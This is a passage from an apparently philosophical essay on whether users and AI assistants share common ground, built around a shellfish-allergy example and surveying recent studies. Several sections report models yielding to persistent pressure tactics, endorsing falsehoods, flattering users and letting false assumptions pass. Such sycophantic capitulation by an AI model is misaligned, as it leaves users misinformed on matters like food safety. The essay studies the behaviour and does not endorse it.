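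Getting all five versions right is a demanding standard. A model that was right 97 percent of the time on each version, with its errors scattered at random, would score about 86 percent. GPT-5.4's errors were clustered. It failed half the sets built on stacked negations, which many people would have to read twice, such as whether it is not the case that it is not true that cats are mammals.

A user asking about paella is more likely to change a few words than to stack negations. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) tested something closer to this everyday rewording, with 15 questions about bird flu from public online discussions. The two models answered each question 30 times in its original form and in five rewordings, and their answers were highly consistent. The researchers compared answers using software that scores similarity of meaning, which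 can miss a single crucial "not". Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with Worden's view that nothing stable lies behind a model's replies.

### Claims that ought to be unshakeable

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, looked for claims that models would refuse to give up under any pressure. Wittgenstein thought people hold some things, such as "I have hands", so firmly that ordinary doubt doesn't affect them, because the rest of what they think depends on them. Philosophers call these *hinge propositions*. Sokol and colleagues chose five candidates: that the Earth isn't flat, that the Apollo landing happened, that Barcelona isn't the capital of Spain, that evolution is true, and that 2 + 2 = 4.

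The experimenters began each conversation by putting forward the false claim, which the model rejected. They then tried to manoeuvre it into a contradiction, choosing each message in light of its last reply. They had four kinds of pressure available:

- arguing that the model only repeats its training data and so doesn't know anything;
- appealing to friendship or trust, and asking the model to prefer the user's judgement to its own;
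- using the model's earlier concessions against it;
- criticising the way it argued, for instance by accusing it of always finding a graceful exit.

They stopped when the model either endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement about the truth.

All eight models in the first round, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave way to appeals to friendship and trust. These models had all come out by October 2025. In February 2026 the researchers tested eight successors. Four of them, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, resisted those appeals, replying that trust doesn't override accuracy. They later gave way to arguments about whether a system that learned everything from data can be certain of anything and, in the most resistant cases, to criticism of how they were arguing.

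Sokol and colleagues don't report how often any of this happened. They ran each pairing of model and claim five times and counted the model as having given way if it did so in any of the five. Their result therefore shows that a persistent and inventive opponent can make a model give way, but not how likely an ordinary user is to do so. Suspending judgement also counts as giving way, so a philosophy student who reads Descartes and decides to withhold judgement about the shape of the Earth would fail too, even though she would still act as if it were round.

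Even an outright endorsement is hard to interpret. After GPT-4o agreed that the Earth is flat, it described the sun circling overhead like a lamp. Sokol and colleagues acknowledge that such elaboration is compatible with reasoning from a supposition. GPT-4o may have been accepting the claim for the purposes of the conversation, much as Bob went along with the martini. One test would be to ask it next for the shortest route from London to Los Angeles and see whether the answer still passes over Greenland, as it does on a globe.

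### False assumptions inside a question

A user can also press a model to accept a claim without arguing for it, by taking it for granted in a question. Suppose she asks how many prawns to add to the paella, "since boiling destroys the allergen". Boiling doesn't destroy it, and an assistant that replies with only a number has accepted a dangerous mistake as part of the conversation's common ground.

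Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, tested language models with questions about German politics. They used four parties' positions on 38 claims from an official voting-advice tool. To find out what a model knew, they asked it directly whether a party held a position and whether that party held the opposite one. They then asked loaded questions, such as whether voters had discovered that the centre-right CDU/CSU wanted to replace the euro with a German currency. The CDU/CSU does not want this, so a good answer points out the mistake. They asked each model every question three times, and annotators judged the replies to the loaded questions.

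| Model | Let the false assumption pass | Unclear | Rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 41.4% | 20.5% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.3% | 48.1% | 20.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.1% | 25.5% | 10.4% |

Ignorance explains only part of this. Even when GPT-4o answered all six direct questions about a fact correctly, it rejected the false assumption all three times in only 52.7 percent of cases. It was also more accurate on direct questions when the right answer was "yes" (89.5 percent) than when it was "no" (63.6 percent). Lachenmaier and colleagues compare this to how people avoid contradicting each other to prevent embarrassment. Stalnaker's accommodation works smoothly when a speaker mentions a sister nobody has heard of, because the speaker is in a position to know, but it does harm when the speaker is wrong about something the hearer knows.

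More recent models still leave many errors uncorrected. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, by putting a false statement in requests for study resources or academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3 percent of their replies across five languages. This figure isn't directly comparable with the German results, because the tasks and most of the models differ. The replies averaged about 47 lines, of which the correction took up two or three. English-speaking participants rated the false statement as inaccurate 28.7 percent of the time after reading replies that only hinted at the error, and 46.7 percent of the time after reading an outright refutation. A model can therefore disagree with a false statement without the user noticing.

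### Current models under pressure

In *Conduct Under Pressure*, Parikh (2026) sent 60 models the same four messages in each of up to nine scenes. In one, a maths teacher insists that 5 × 9 is 54 and becomes contemptuous. In others, users want a false doctor's note or approval of a bad plan. Newer and more capable models gave way less often. Giving way correlated with a public index of capability at −0.64 on the first three scenes and −0.69 on the six that Parikh added later.

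The newest models had one conspicuous weak spot, a scenario in which a user announces that she is leaving nursing school in her last semester to run an Etsy shop, and eventually asks, "Can you just be happy for me?" All nine OpenAI models released in 2026 gave way both times, and so did Claude Opus 5.5. GPT-6 Sol warned the user twice, then told her it was happy for her and apologised for dwelling on the risks. Parikh counts this as giving way but adds that a reasonable person might do the same. GPT-6 Sol's response is weak evidence that it held no view steadily enough to share, because it never took back what it had said about the risks.

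Models often respond politely to a challenge without giving up their claim. Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, challenged models once after an initial answer. The models validated the user in 85 percent of their replies but kept their original claim in 65 percent. Very small models are worse at keeping correct answers. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), two models with one to one and a half billion parameters abandoned correct trivia answers for wrong ones in 42 to 43 percent of cases, while after the same pushback they corrected only about 13 percent of their wrong answers. Size isn't the only factor, though. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (2026), DeepSeek kept only 57 to 69 percent of its correct answers when users questioned them.

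A model may reverse its answer because it has reconsidered or because it gives in to pressure, and counting reversals doesn't distinguish the two. To separate them, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, replayed conversations with eleven frontier models, both with and without a single line of pushback. On arithmetic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to pressure by redoing the calculation, and it gave up wrong answers far more readily than right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 often just switched. When a user stated the opposite view with fair confidence, it changed its answer in 98 percent of the replies that showed no working.

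Huang and Zhang also used short moral stories. In one, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Claude Sonnet 5 had called this acceptable in all 21 trial answers, but changed its verdict when the user expressed a fairly confident opinion that the act was wrong. Claude Opus 5 didn't change its verdict on any of the stories in response to the same line. GPT-5-mini shifted by 38 percentage points when users stated an opposing opinion and by less than 5 when they mildly disputed its answer, whereas Haiku 4.5 shifted more in response to the mild dispute than to the opinion.

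It is therefore misleading to call a model steady or unsteady without naming the subject and the kind of pressure. In Parikh's scenes, Anthropic's models gave way less than OpenAI's. *SayDo* (2026) found the reverse when models had to refuse hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a robot. In 220 trials with the robot, Claude Fable 5.2 carried out the original instruction only twice but gave way to pushback in another 54. The GPT models never gave way in 1,131 trials with pushback.

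A model can also fail by holding on to something for too long. *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) gave models clues about a video one at a time. Four frontier models repeated their previous answer on 14.7 to 29.4 percent of turns where a new clue had ruled it out, and some open models did so more than half the time. Similarly, a user who tells an assistant that her allergy test came back negative doesn't want it to keep leaving prawns out of her recipes.

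### From one conversation to another

Current models mostly give the same advice when asked the same question in a new conversation. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions to several models ten times each. GPT 5.5 answered 97.0 percent of them consistently, Gemini 3.1 94.4 percent and Claude 4.7 92.2 percent. The ten answers counted as consistent if they were more likely to support one another than not, which is a fairly lenient threshold. Two runs of Gemini 3.1 agreed on the default permissions for files on a Linux computer, but only one recommended stricter settings for private data.

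But conversations don't always start afresh. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) questioned models before and after they debated a topic or read extensively about it. After ten rounds of debate, GPT-5's stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions had shifted in 54.7 percent of cases. Grok 4's stated positions shifted on 27.2 percent of political questions after it read texts, with no one trying to persuade it. Neither model is current, and GPT-5 hardly changed its stated views when it did its own research.

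The models' actions also changed, but not always to the same extent as their stated positions. When another model used factual arguments to persuade GPT-5, GPT-5's stated positions shifted in 72.7 percent of cases and its choices of action in 43.3 percent. This kind of drift may be more troubling for common ground than a change the user can see, because a user who argues an assistant out of a claim knows she has done so. If long reading has changed what the assistant is inclined to recommend, she may keep relying on a position it no longer takes.

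### How much steadiness common ground requires

Theories that define common ground as mutual belief are the hardest for a model to satisfy. Someone who believes that washing a wound is fine will normally still believe it after one person disagrees. A quasi-belief requires a similar pattern of behaviour, and it is harder to say what Sonnet 5 quasi-believed about the wound than what Claude Opus 4.6 quasi-believes about the shape of the Earth, since Opus 4.6 gave up its position only after a long sceptical argument.

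Acceptance for a single conversation requires the least steadiness, because it may end when its purpose does. The assistant has to keep using the allergy as a premise however the user words her request, but it doesn't have to insist on the allergy if she withdraws it. Suppose she says, "Surely a stock made from prawn heads doesn't count." She is mistaken about what follows from the allergy but hasn't withdrawn it, so an assistant that agrees with her has stopped reasoning from a premise that is still in force.

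On the commitment theory, a model that wavers may still have made a commitment. People break commitments and retract claims, which they can do only if they made them first. If the assistant calls the paella safe and then openly takes that back, both sides can see that the claim is no longer settled, so they still have common ground, though it has changed. The theory still faces the question of whether anyone can hold a model to a claim, but that question would arise even if the model never changed its answers.

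Giving way is often right, and not only when a user corrects a fact about herself. An unsure speaker should also give some weight to another opinion. Models partly do this. Huang and Zhang found that the effect of an opposing opinion was about 40 percentage points larger when a model's own answers were already divided. In Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues' *Who Flips?* (2026), models that expressed more uncertainty at the start were more likely to change their answers later. Uncertainty can't justify the verdict on the wound, though, because Sonnet 5 had given the same answer every time.

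Neither Sokol and colleagues nor Lachenmaier and colleagues ran their tests on people, so their results don't show how people would fare. The nearest well-known comparison is Solomon Asch's work in the 1950s. Participants judged which of several lines matched another in length, after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. They went along with the actors about a third of the time, and roughly three quarters of them did so at least once. A group puts more pressure on someone than one user does, and many participants privately knew better. Still, if one lapse showed that someone held nothing steadily enough to share, most of Asch's participants would have had no common ground with him about the lines.

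## Whether anything is mutual between user and model

A model could consistently account for a user's shellfish allergy, however the user worded a request, and still have no common ground with the user. This consistency concerns how the model uses the information, while common ground also depends on what information each side takes the other to have. Theorists therefore require more than one level of sharing, though they disagree about how many.

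### Three levels or infinitely many

Some of the three levels in Bach and Harnish's definition of mutual belief can hold without the others. Suppose an assistant has found the allergy in the user's old email to a restaurant, and that, for now, having the information counts as believing it. The first level holds, but the second doesn't, because the user doesn't know that the assistant has seen the email.

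Now suppose she looks through her memory settings and finds a note about the allergy, but the assistant can't tell that she has looked. Each side believes that both have the information. The third level is still missing, because the assistant doesn't know that she knows it has the note. So it has reason to explain how it found out before leaving out the prawns, though she would find the explanation unnecessary.

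Beyond the third level, such differences rarely affect what anyone should say. Bach and Harnish thought that spies or "deceptive intimates" might diverge at the fourth level or higher, but that a whole community could not have beliefs of that kind. Other theorists let the levels continue forever. Bart Geurts examines their arguments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In one, Fred tells Wilma that there is beer in the fridge. She can work out that he believes she believes him, he can work out that she has worked this out, and so on, apparently without end. Geurts replies that this shows at most that the two are entitled to form these beliefs, not that they have formed them.

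A second argument comes from the logic of possible worlds, in which a diagram of three worlds and four arrows can represent a person with infinitely many beliefs about their own beliefs. But the same logic implies that anyone who believes anything also believes Pythagoras's theorem, so it describes real believers poorly.

Geurts rejects the usual objection to infinitely many levels of belief, that speakers would have to check them one by one, because a short formula such as "everyone believes it at every level" can represent the whole series. The more serious difficulty is that the parties would still need to have all those beliefs. Stephen Schiffer suggested in 1972 that most of them are implicit, in the way that an Oxford don knows his grandmother never married Mussolini without having considered it. But the don would agree at once if asked, whereas nobody would readily agree to knowing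 something at the seventy-sixth level.

People probably don't have infinitely many levels of belief about what the other person believes, so it would be unfair to exclude a model for lacking them. If common ground consists of beliefs, a model has to manage two or three of these levels.

### Lewis's three conditions

David Lewis avoided the problem in *Convention* (1969) by using reasons to believe in place of beliefs. He called the result "common knowledge", a name he later recognised as a mistake, because his definition doesn't require anyone to know or even believe anything. As Geurts presents it, a proposition p is common ground in a group in a situation S when:

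1. each member has some reason to think that the group is in S;
2. S gives each of them reason to think that all of them have such a reason;
3. S also gives each of them reason to think that p is true.

Lewis used "indicate" to mean giving someone reason to believe something. He also assumed that the members of the group are rational, and made assumptions about their background information and their standards for drawing conclusions from evidence. He argued that infinitely many levels of reasons to believe then follow. His proof had gaps, and several later writers have proposed ways to fill them. The infinity is not a problem in this version, because someone can have a reason to believe a thing without believing it, just as she can have a reason to complain and say nothing.

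A chat transcript that both sides have in front of them looks like a favourable case. Let S be the situation in which the transcript contains the user's request to remember her allergy and the assistant's reply, "I'll remember." Let p be the proposition that she is allergic to shellfish. Suppose also that a model can have reasons to believe things. The first two levels then follow:

- **First level.** The user can see the exchange and the model's context window contains it, so both have reason to believe that they are in S. People are normally right about their own allergies, so S indicates p to both of them. Both therefore have reason to believe p.
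- **Second level.** The reply shows the user that her message arrived, even if it is weak evidence that the assistant will act on it. Markers in the model's text identify the message as hers. S therefore indicates to each side that both have reason to believe they are in S. If each also has reason to expect the other to draw the same conclusion from S, each has reason to believe that both have reason to believe p.

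Repeating the second step gives a third level, a fourth, and so on. Neither side has to think any of this through.

### Where the derivation breaks

Suppose that, late in a long conversation, the software replaces the user's request with a summary that omits the allergy. The model no longer has a reason to believe that they are in S, so the first condition fails. The user can still see her request, so she still has a reason to believe that the assistant has the information. Nothing on her screen shows that this reason is now misleading, so the allergy still seems mutual to her.

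The derivation can also fail on the user's side, as it does with the restaurant email. She may have no reason to think the assistant has read it, even though both have reason to believe she is allergic. The deployer's hidden instructions create a similar gap. If they tell the assistant to favour a particular seafood restaurant, the assistant has information about the conversation that the user has no reason to suspect.

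A user can lose common ground by learning how assistants work. Once she knows that chat applications sometimes drop old messages, she has less reason to believe that, late in a long conversation, the model still has the message where she mentioned the allergy, even if it does. She can restore the common ground by mentioning the allergy again. The application could also show her which messages the model still has, which would be better evidence than the transcript.

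### Whether a model can have a reason to believe

A "wet paint" sign gives people in a park a reason to believe that the bench is wet, but it gives the bench no reason to believe anything, presumably because a bench can't form beliefs. If only things that can form beliefs can have reasons to believe, applying Lewis's theory to models still depends on the dispute about whether models have beliefs, even though the theory requires a party only to be able to form the relevant belief, not to hold it.

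Geurts describes reasons to believe as normative. If Barney has reason to believe that his boss is a fool, he is entitled to believe it, and in some circumstances he ought to. Users already apply such standards to assistants. If an assistant recommends a prawn stock despite having clear information about the allergy, the user can say that it should have known better. That alone proves little, since people also say that a smoke alarm should have gone off, meaning only that it is broken. But an assistant can also weigh the allergy against later evidence, such as a negative test result, and change the recipe, so it makes more sense to criticise how an assistant handled the evidence than how an alarm did.

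Someone who doubts that models have real beliefs can extend Chalmers's vocabulary to quasi-reasons. A model would have a quasi-reason to believe p if the text in its context supports p by ordinary standards and it can form a quasi-belief in response. The user and the model could then satisfy Lewis's conditions, amended to allow quasi-reasons. This requires less than mutual commitment does. A reason to believe isn't owed to anyone, so nobody has to be able to sanction the model, but the user also isn't entitled to hold the model to anything.

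Lewis's theory also allows for actual beliefs. Geurts points out that people can form beliefs that match their first few levels of reasons, provided they have the mental resources to work them out. A model might have sufficient reason to conclude that the user knows it has received her message without ever drawing that conclusion. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

### Models as bystanders

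To reach the second level, a model has to keep track of what the user believes even when she is wrong. *KaBLE*, a test that Suzgun and colleagues introduced in 2025, showed that models often have trouble with this. *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It* (2026) reports that when a user states a false belief, models often fact-check it instead of acknowledging that she holds it. The task is harder when a further level is added, as in the question "Where does Alice think Bob will search?" To answer, a model must represent what Alice thinks Bob believes, which may differ from what he does believe. *Mind the Perspective* (2026) presents a method that explicitly constructs these nested perspectives, and reports robust gains on such questions.

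Real conversations are messier than these puzzles. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (Kowalyshyn and Scheutz, 2025) used recordings of pairs in which one person searched a building while the other directed the search remotely from an incomplete map. Three language models and two human annotators read transcripts of six conversations (1,142 utterances) and recorded what each speaker believed, wanted and had agreed to do. The annotators then repeated the work with video of the search, and their second set of annotations was the standard for comparison.

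Across the six conversations, the humans added 233 beliefs that the evidence didn't support, compared with 446 for Gemma, 645 for o3-mini and 1,510 for Claude Sonnet 4. But the humans made many other mistakes, and in three of the conversations o3-mini had fewer total discrepancies than they did. Even that comparison is shaky, because each model judged its own records and Claude judged the humans'. When the researchers checked one conversation, only 52 percent of the discrepancies Claude had found in the human records were real. The humans' lower count of unsupported beliefs is suggestive, but the study can't establish whether humans or models track beliefs better overall.

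Zhu, Bradford and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Partial Information Puzzles*, asked models to infer which beliefs a whole group shared. Three people each saw a different side of a Lego structure and together instructed a fourth, who built it. The models' lists of shared beliefs overlapped little with those the researchers calculated from logical rules. GPT-5-mini, with some help from GPT-5, had the highest average overlap over whole conversations, at 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the rules were a weak standard, because the beliefs they produced had an overlap of only 0.37 with the structures people actually built.

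In *Seeing Is Not Sharing* (2026), Li, Gatt and Poesio describe a more specific error. They tested models that process images and text on conversations in which one person guides another along a route, using maps that don't quite match. The models had to judge whether the two people understood an expression in the same way. Seeing the maps improved the models' overall performance but also made them too ready to find agreement, because some took the maps' contents as evidence that the two people understood each other. The bias was clearest in a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B. An assistant with the same bias might treat everything in its context window as common ground with the user, including the restaurant email.

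### Models as players

In all these studies, the models judged other people's conversations. *Beneath the Surface* (Ahuja, Li and Lampinen, 2026) instead made them participants in a game based on *Dixit*. A player secretly picks a picture card, gives a clue to it, and scores only if some but not all of the other players identify the card. It therefore helps if the player and one opponent both know something the others don't.

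The researchers gave two copies of a model the same set of stories and told each copy which other player knew them. The stronger models could use these shared stories in their clues. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for instance, hinted at a picture of a turkey by alluding to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories. The strongest models gave 30 to 50 percent fewer clues that everyone could solve, although many of their clues were still too obvious.

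The researchers then gave the stories to both Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In some games they told each model that the other had the stories too, and in others they didn't. Both models had access to the previous three rounds, so they had some chance of inferring this without being told. The researchers checked the models' written reasoning for signs of awareness that the stories were shared.

| Model | Told that the other had the stories? | Clues that used a story | Awareness (0 to 1) | Score for giving clues |
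|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 96% | 0.96 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 83% | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | Yes | 93% | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | No | 20% | 0.10 | 1.2 |

GPT-5 mostly stopped using the stories when nobody told it that they were shared. Gemini kept using them and scored slightly better, but showed almost no sign of realising why its clues worked. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that the stories simply influenced its choice of words. Gemini did as well as a player who knew what was shared, which is a reason not to infer mutual belief from success. The evidence about awareness is less firm, since a model may not write down everything that affects its choices. The study also had no human comparison group, and three rounds may be too few to support a firm conclusion.

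An ordinary chat resembles the games in which the models knew who had the stories, because markers in the text identify the user's messages. The restaurant email is closer to the other games, because the model has to work out whether she knows that it has the information. Neither Gemini nor GPT-5 did this well in those games.

### Checking that the other side has understood

People infer what is mutual, and they also work to make things mutual. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* outlines a theory that Herbert Clark and others developed in the 1980s. On this theory, what someone says enters the common ground only once both sides have enough evidence that the other has understood and accepted it. Clark called the process of reaching this point *grounding*. It includes asking what someone meant, asking for more detail, and saying "right".

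Early chat models did little to establish common ground. Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took human conversations about emotional support, language teaching and charitable giving, and had GPT-3.5 write the next message in place of the supporter, teacher or fundraiser. On average, the model's messages were 77.5 percent less likely than the humans' to contain a grounding act, such as a request for clarification. The model never asked for clarification in the conversations about emotional support or charitable giving. The researchers also compared training methods and found that training on people's preferences between replies reduced grounding, which suggests one cause.

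*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in real chat logs two years later. Users asked for clarification three times as often as assistants did and followed up about sixteen times as often. Instead of asking, the assistants tended to give more than the user had requested, and did so in 45 percent of their turns. They also acknowledged users too often, which can give a false impression of understanding. On a test built from such logs, models including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always behaved correctly when no question was needed, but when one was needed, they took the right initiative only about 2 percent of the time.

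Newer models ask more clarifying questions, though not always about what the user left out. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer for a user. On information tasks, where users most often left requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0 percent of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8 percent. No other model exceeded 5 percent. Of the 609 questions asked by all the models combined, only 24 percent concerned something the user had left out, while 53 percent concerned something she had already stated. If an assistant asks whether a user has any allergies just after she has mentioned one, she has evidence that they share less common ground than she thought.

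Training can change how often models ask clarifying questions. In *CLEAT* (2026), a model trained to clarify asked before answering 85.6 percent of vague instructions. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), trained models asked more effective questions but stopped too early when they could choose how many to ask. The shortage of questions therefore seems to come more from training than from a fixed limit of language models.

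More questions don't guarantee more common ground. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions. Compared with the other group, they felt better understood, spent less time reviewing the assistant's answers, and accepted more of the flawed answers unchanged (52 percent versus 39 percent). They were especially likely to accept a flawed answer when the mistake lay in a part of the decision that a question had covered. For example, the assistant might ask whether someone wanted to install the lock himself, respect that preference, and then recommend a lock that would arrive a week after his deadline.

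In such a case the user believes that he and the assistant both take the deadline as settled, but he is wrong about the assistant. The assistant's questions have strengthened his belief that it takes the deadline as settled, without ensuring that it does. Similarly, a user whom an assistant has asked to choose between chicken and rabbit might be less likely to notice the prawn stock.

### Building on what has been settled

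Common ground should also make conversation easier as it grows. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, using pictures of baskets that have no obvious names. One partner described twelve baskets so that the other could put them in order, and each pair did this four times. Human pairs improved from about 80 percent correct to over 90 percent while using fewer words. One pair ended up calling a basket the "scary rodent", and another referred to "the one we worked hard on last time".

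Accuracy for pairs of GPT-5.2 models fell from 92 percent to 77 percent, although both models had the full history of the conversation. The describing model kept giving long descriptions, and its partner often repeated a whole description back where a person would have typed "got it". When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a human, accuracy started at around 85 percent and fell by about 15 points a round.

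The researchers had switched off the model's reasoning so that it would reply quickly. In a few further runs with reasoning on, accuracy for pairs of models stayed between 83 and 100 percent. Zeng and colleagues still saw no evidence of common ground, because accuracy didn't rise steadily, but a pair that starts above 90 percent has little room to improve. The persistent wordiness is better evidence that the models lacked common ground, since a partner who counts on an agreed name can stop describing the basket. But the wordiness may partly reflect a trained habit of being thorough, and a model can have a belief about what its partner knows without using it to shorten its descriptions.

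### Communicating without common ground

Perhaps an assistant can be understood without common ground. Geurts asks what a present-day reader of *On the Origin of Species* could have in common with Darwin. The reader can believe now what Darwin believed in 1859, so they might share mutual beliefs across time, if Darwin's were about whoever would read the book. Mutual commitment is harder to imagine, since Darwin could hardly have made commitments to someone born a century after his death. An anonymous pamphlet is a clearer case of understanding without common ground, because its author has no basis for beliefs about what a reader will find credible.

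Talk with an assistant differs from both cases in the most important respects. The model writes its reply for one person, within seconds, from text that includes what she has just written. She can object, and the next reply can take that into account. The model may not know who she is, and she may not know exactly what she is talking to, but this need not prevent common ground, since strangers at a bus stop can establish that the bus is late without learning each other's names. The assistant also has the user's own statement about her allergy, whereas the pamphlet's author had no information about the reader's beliefs.

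Some exchanges are more like reading a pamphlet. If the user asks how Valencians make paella, reads the answer and closes the window, she has learned something from the many writers whose text went into the training data. She has no common ground with those writers, and she didn't need any to understand the answer.

Geurts also notes that anyone can make sense of "Pedro owns a donkey. He beats it" without knowing who Pedro is or who wrote the sentences. Similarly, a model may be able to interpret "and what about Friday?" from the preceding text alone. A sensible answer would then show that the model can follow the text, but not that it tracks what the user takes it to know.

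Mutuality matters more when the user leaves something out. When she asks about Friday without mentioning shellfish, she relies on the assistant to have the information about her allergy and to understand that she still expects it to be taken into account. A reader of a pamphlet never relies on its author in this way. The user could instead repeat the allergy in every request, but common ground is useful largely because it spares her that repetition.

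## Whether common ground lasts, and which entity would hold it

A diner tells her waiter that she can't eat shellfish, and a different waiter brings the next course. She still has common ground with the first waiter, but it doesn't help her with the second unless somebody has told him. A user who returns to an assistant after a week may be in the same position. If she mentioned an allergy last time, it can still be common ground only if the party she told is still there and has kept that information, even though the assistant's name is the same.

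### Candidates for the other party

Philosophers use the term *individuation problem* for the question of which of a language model's processes and outputs belong to the same mind, or to whatever it has in place of one. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) list five conditions that Chalmers sets for an answer. The entity should be a single system that does the processing that produces the replies and lasts through the conversation. Its apparent beliefs and desires should be coherent, and it should actually have (or quasi-have) them.

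The weights are a poor candidate for holding common ground. Chalmers objects that a model in this sense is an abstract object, that it doesn't change during a conversation, and that it behaves very differently in different conversations. The lack of change matters most here, because common ground grows as people talk. The same weights may also be in use in an unrelated conversation at the same time.

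The hardware is no better a candidate for the party that holds common ground. A company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each machine may serve many people at once. If the party were a machine, the user might tell one party about her allergy and get her paella recipe from another.

Chalmers therefore looks for something that software creates and that different machines can run in turn. The forum post *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats his comparison with Amazon's online shopping cart, which is a real virtual object that shoppers can put things in, even though machines around the world keep it running. Another such object is a *virtual instance*, a model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware.

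Chalmers prefers the *thread*, because a conversation can pass from one model to another without seeming to lose the interlocutor. He defines a thread as a series of instances in which each succeeds the one before it by receiving that instance's conversational history, including the latest message and reply, as its own context (quoted in Congdon, 2025, *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*). He describes succession as roughly a memory relation.

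A further candidate is the character that the assistant presents. The candidates give different answers about what happens to the party in the allergy example:

| If the party is... | When the user starts a new conversation | When a different model takes over mid-conversation |
|---|---|---|
| the weights | It stays the same, but it never learned of the allergy | A new party replaces it |
| the hardware | It may change, as it may between any two messages | It may or may not change |
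| a virtual instance | A new party replaces it | A new party replaces it |
| a thread | A new party replaces it, unless a memory note can continue a thread | It stays the same |
| the character | It stays the same | It stays the same if the new model presents the same character |

### When another model takes over

Some services send easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a model that reasons at length. A user might tell the fast model about her allergy and then have the other model plan her paella, without noticing the switch. On Chalmers's account, she is talking to the same thread throughout, but Beckmann and Butlin think she is talking to a new mind after the switch.

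Their argument depends on how a model uses earlier text. As the model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that encode what it has found at that point, and it uses them when processing later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, which is small by current standards, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier positions. Some of what these links carry resembles an intention. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" was active before Claude began the new line, and it steered the line towards that ending.

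The philosopher Jonathan Birch holds that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of a conversation with the next, and concludes that the lasting interlocutor is an illusion. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored numbers connect the steps far more richly than a transcript could. But a new model can't use its predecessor's numbers, because they work only with the weights that produced them, so it has to read the transcript from the start and compute its own. It will probably represent the topic in a similar way, but if it took over halfway through the line about the rabbit, it might end the line differently. When the same model moves to another machine, it usually rebuilds almost exactly the same numbers, so Beckmann and Butlin allow that a virtual instance may survive the move.

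They may be right about minds, but a change of model seems to damage common ground less than it damages a plan. The planned word "rabbit" was never common ground, because Claude hadn't written it and no reader could have known it was coming. What the user and the assistant have settled is mostly in their messages, which the new model reads. A mentalist can still object that the new model has to accept the allergy for itself. It might be less careful than its predecessor and agree that a stock made from prawn heads doesn't count. Organisations keep their commitments when staff leave, so commitment theorists have less reason to worry about the switch itself, but they still need somebody who is bound throughout.

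Congdon objects that even threads may be too coarse. In principle, two models could write alternate tokens of one reply, and he expects the reply would still be coherent, though he hasn't tried it. He also mentions models that send each token through different sets of weights. He concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens, and that people may be reading continuity into replies that are merely coherent. Beckmann and Butlin point out that models that switch weights this way still use the same links to earlier text for every token, so the switching doesn't break the connection. Alternating between two separate models would break it. If Congdon is right, no thread lasts long enough to share anything, because a party has to be there both when the user mentions the allergy and when she asks for the recipe.

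### The character on the screen

Few users think they are talking to a thread. Chalmers has received hundreds of emails from people who believe that a new entity has emerged from weeks or months of conversation with a language model. They often give it a name and worry about its future. These people assume that their partner outlasts any one conversation, and so does anyone who makes the more ordinary claim that ChatGPT knows about her allergy.

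Beckmann and Butlin think that philosophers have paid too little attention to such characters. They define a *persona* as a stable profile of dispositions that one can identify again and interpret as a character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. They cite an experiment in which researchers had three open models play 275 characters and compared the models' internal activity. In all three, the largest difference was between characters close to the usual helpful assistant, such as a librarian, and characters far from it, such as a demon. Beckmann and Butlin take such findings as evidence that some personas are more than passing performances. They propose two candidates, one combining a persona with a single conversation and the other combining a persona with a particular model.

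A persona that belongs to the model would still be there next week, and it would presumably still be helpful and careful about allergies in general. But this user's allergy was never part of the persona, so it gives her someone lasting to share common ground with without preserving what they shared.

Characters can also change within a conversation. Congdon asks whether a user who orders an assistant to act as a Python interpreter and output only code is then dealing with a different interlocutor. Beckmann and Butlin report that a model's internal representation of whether a claim is true depends partly on the persona it has adopted. Suppose the user asks the assistant to play a villainous chef, and the chef offers her prawns. If the assistant still leaves prawns off the real shopping list, her allergy has remained common ground during the role-play, much as an actor still knows about a colleague's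 allergy while his character is poisoning her. The party to the common ground would then be something other than the character speaking. If prawns turn up on the list, she has lost the common ground through the change of character, although neither side withdrew anything.

### When a conversation outgrows the window

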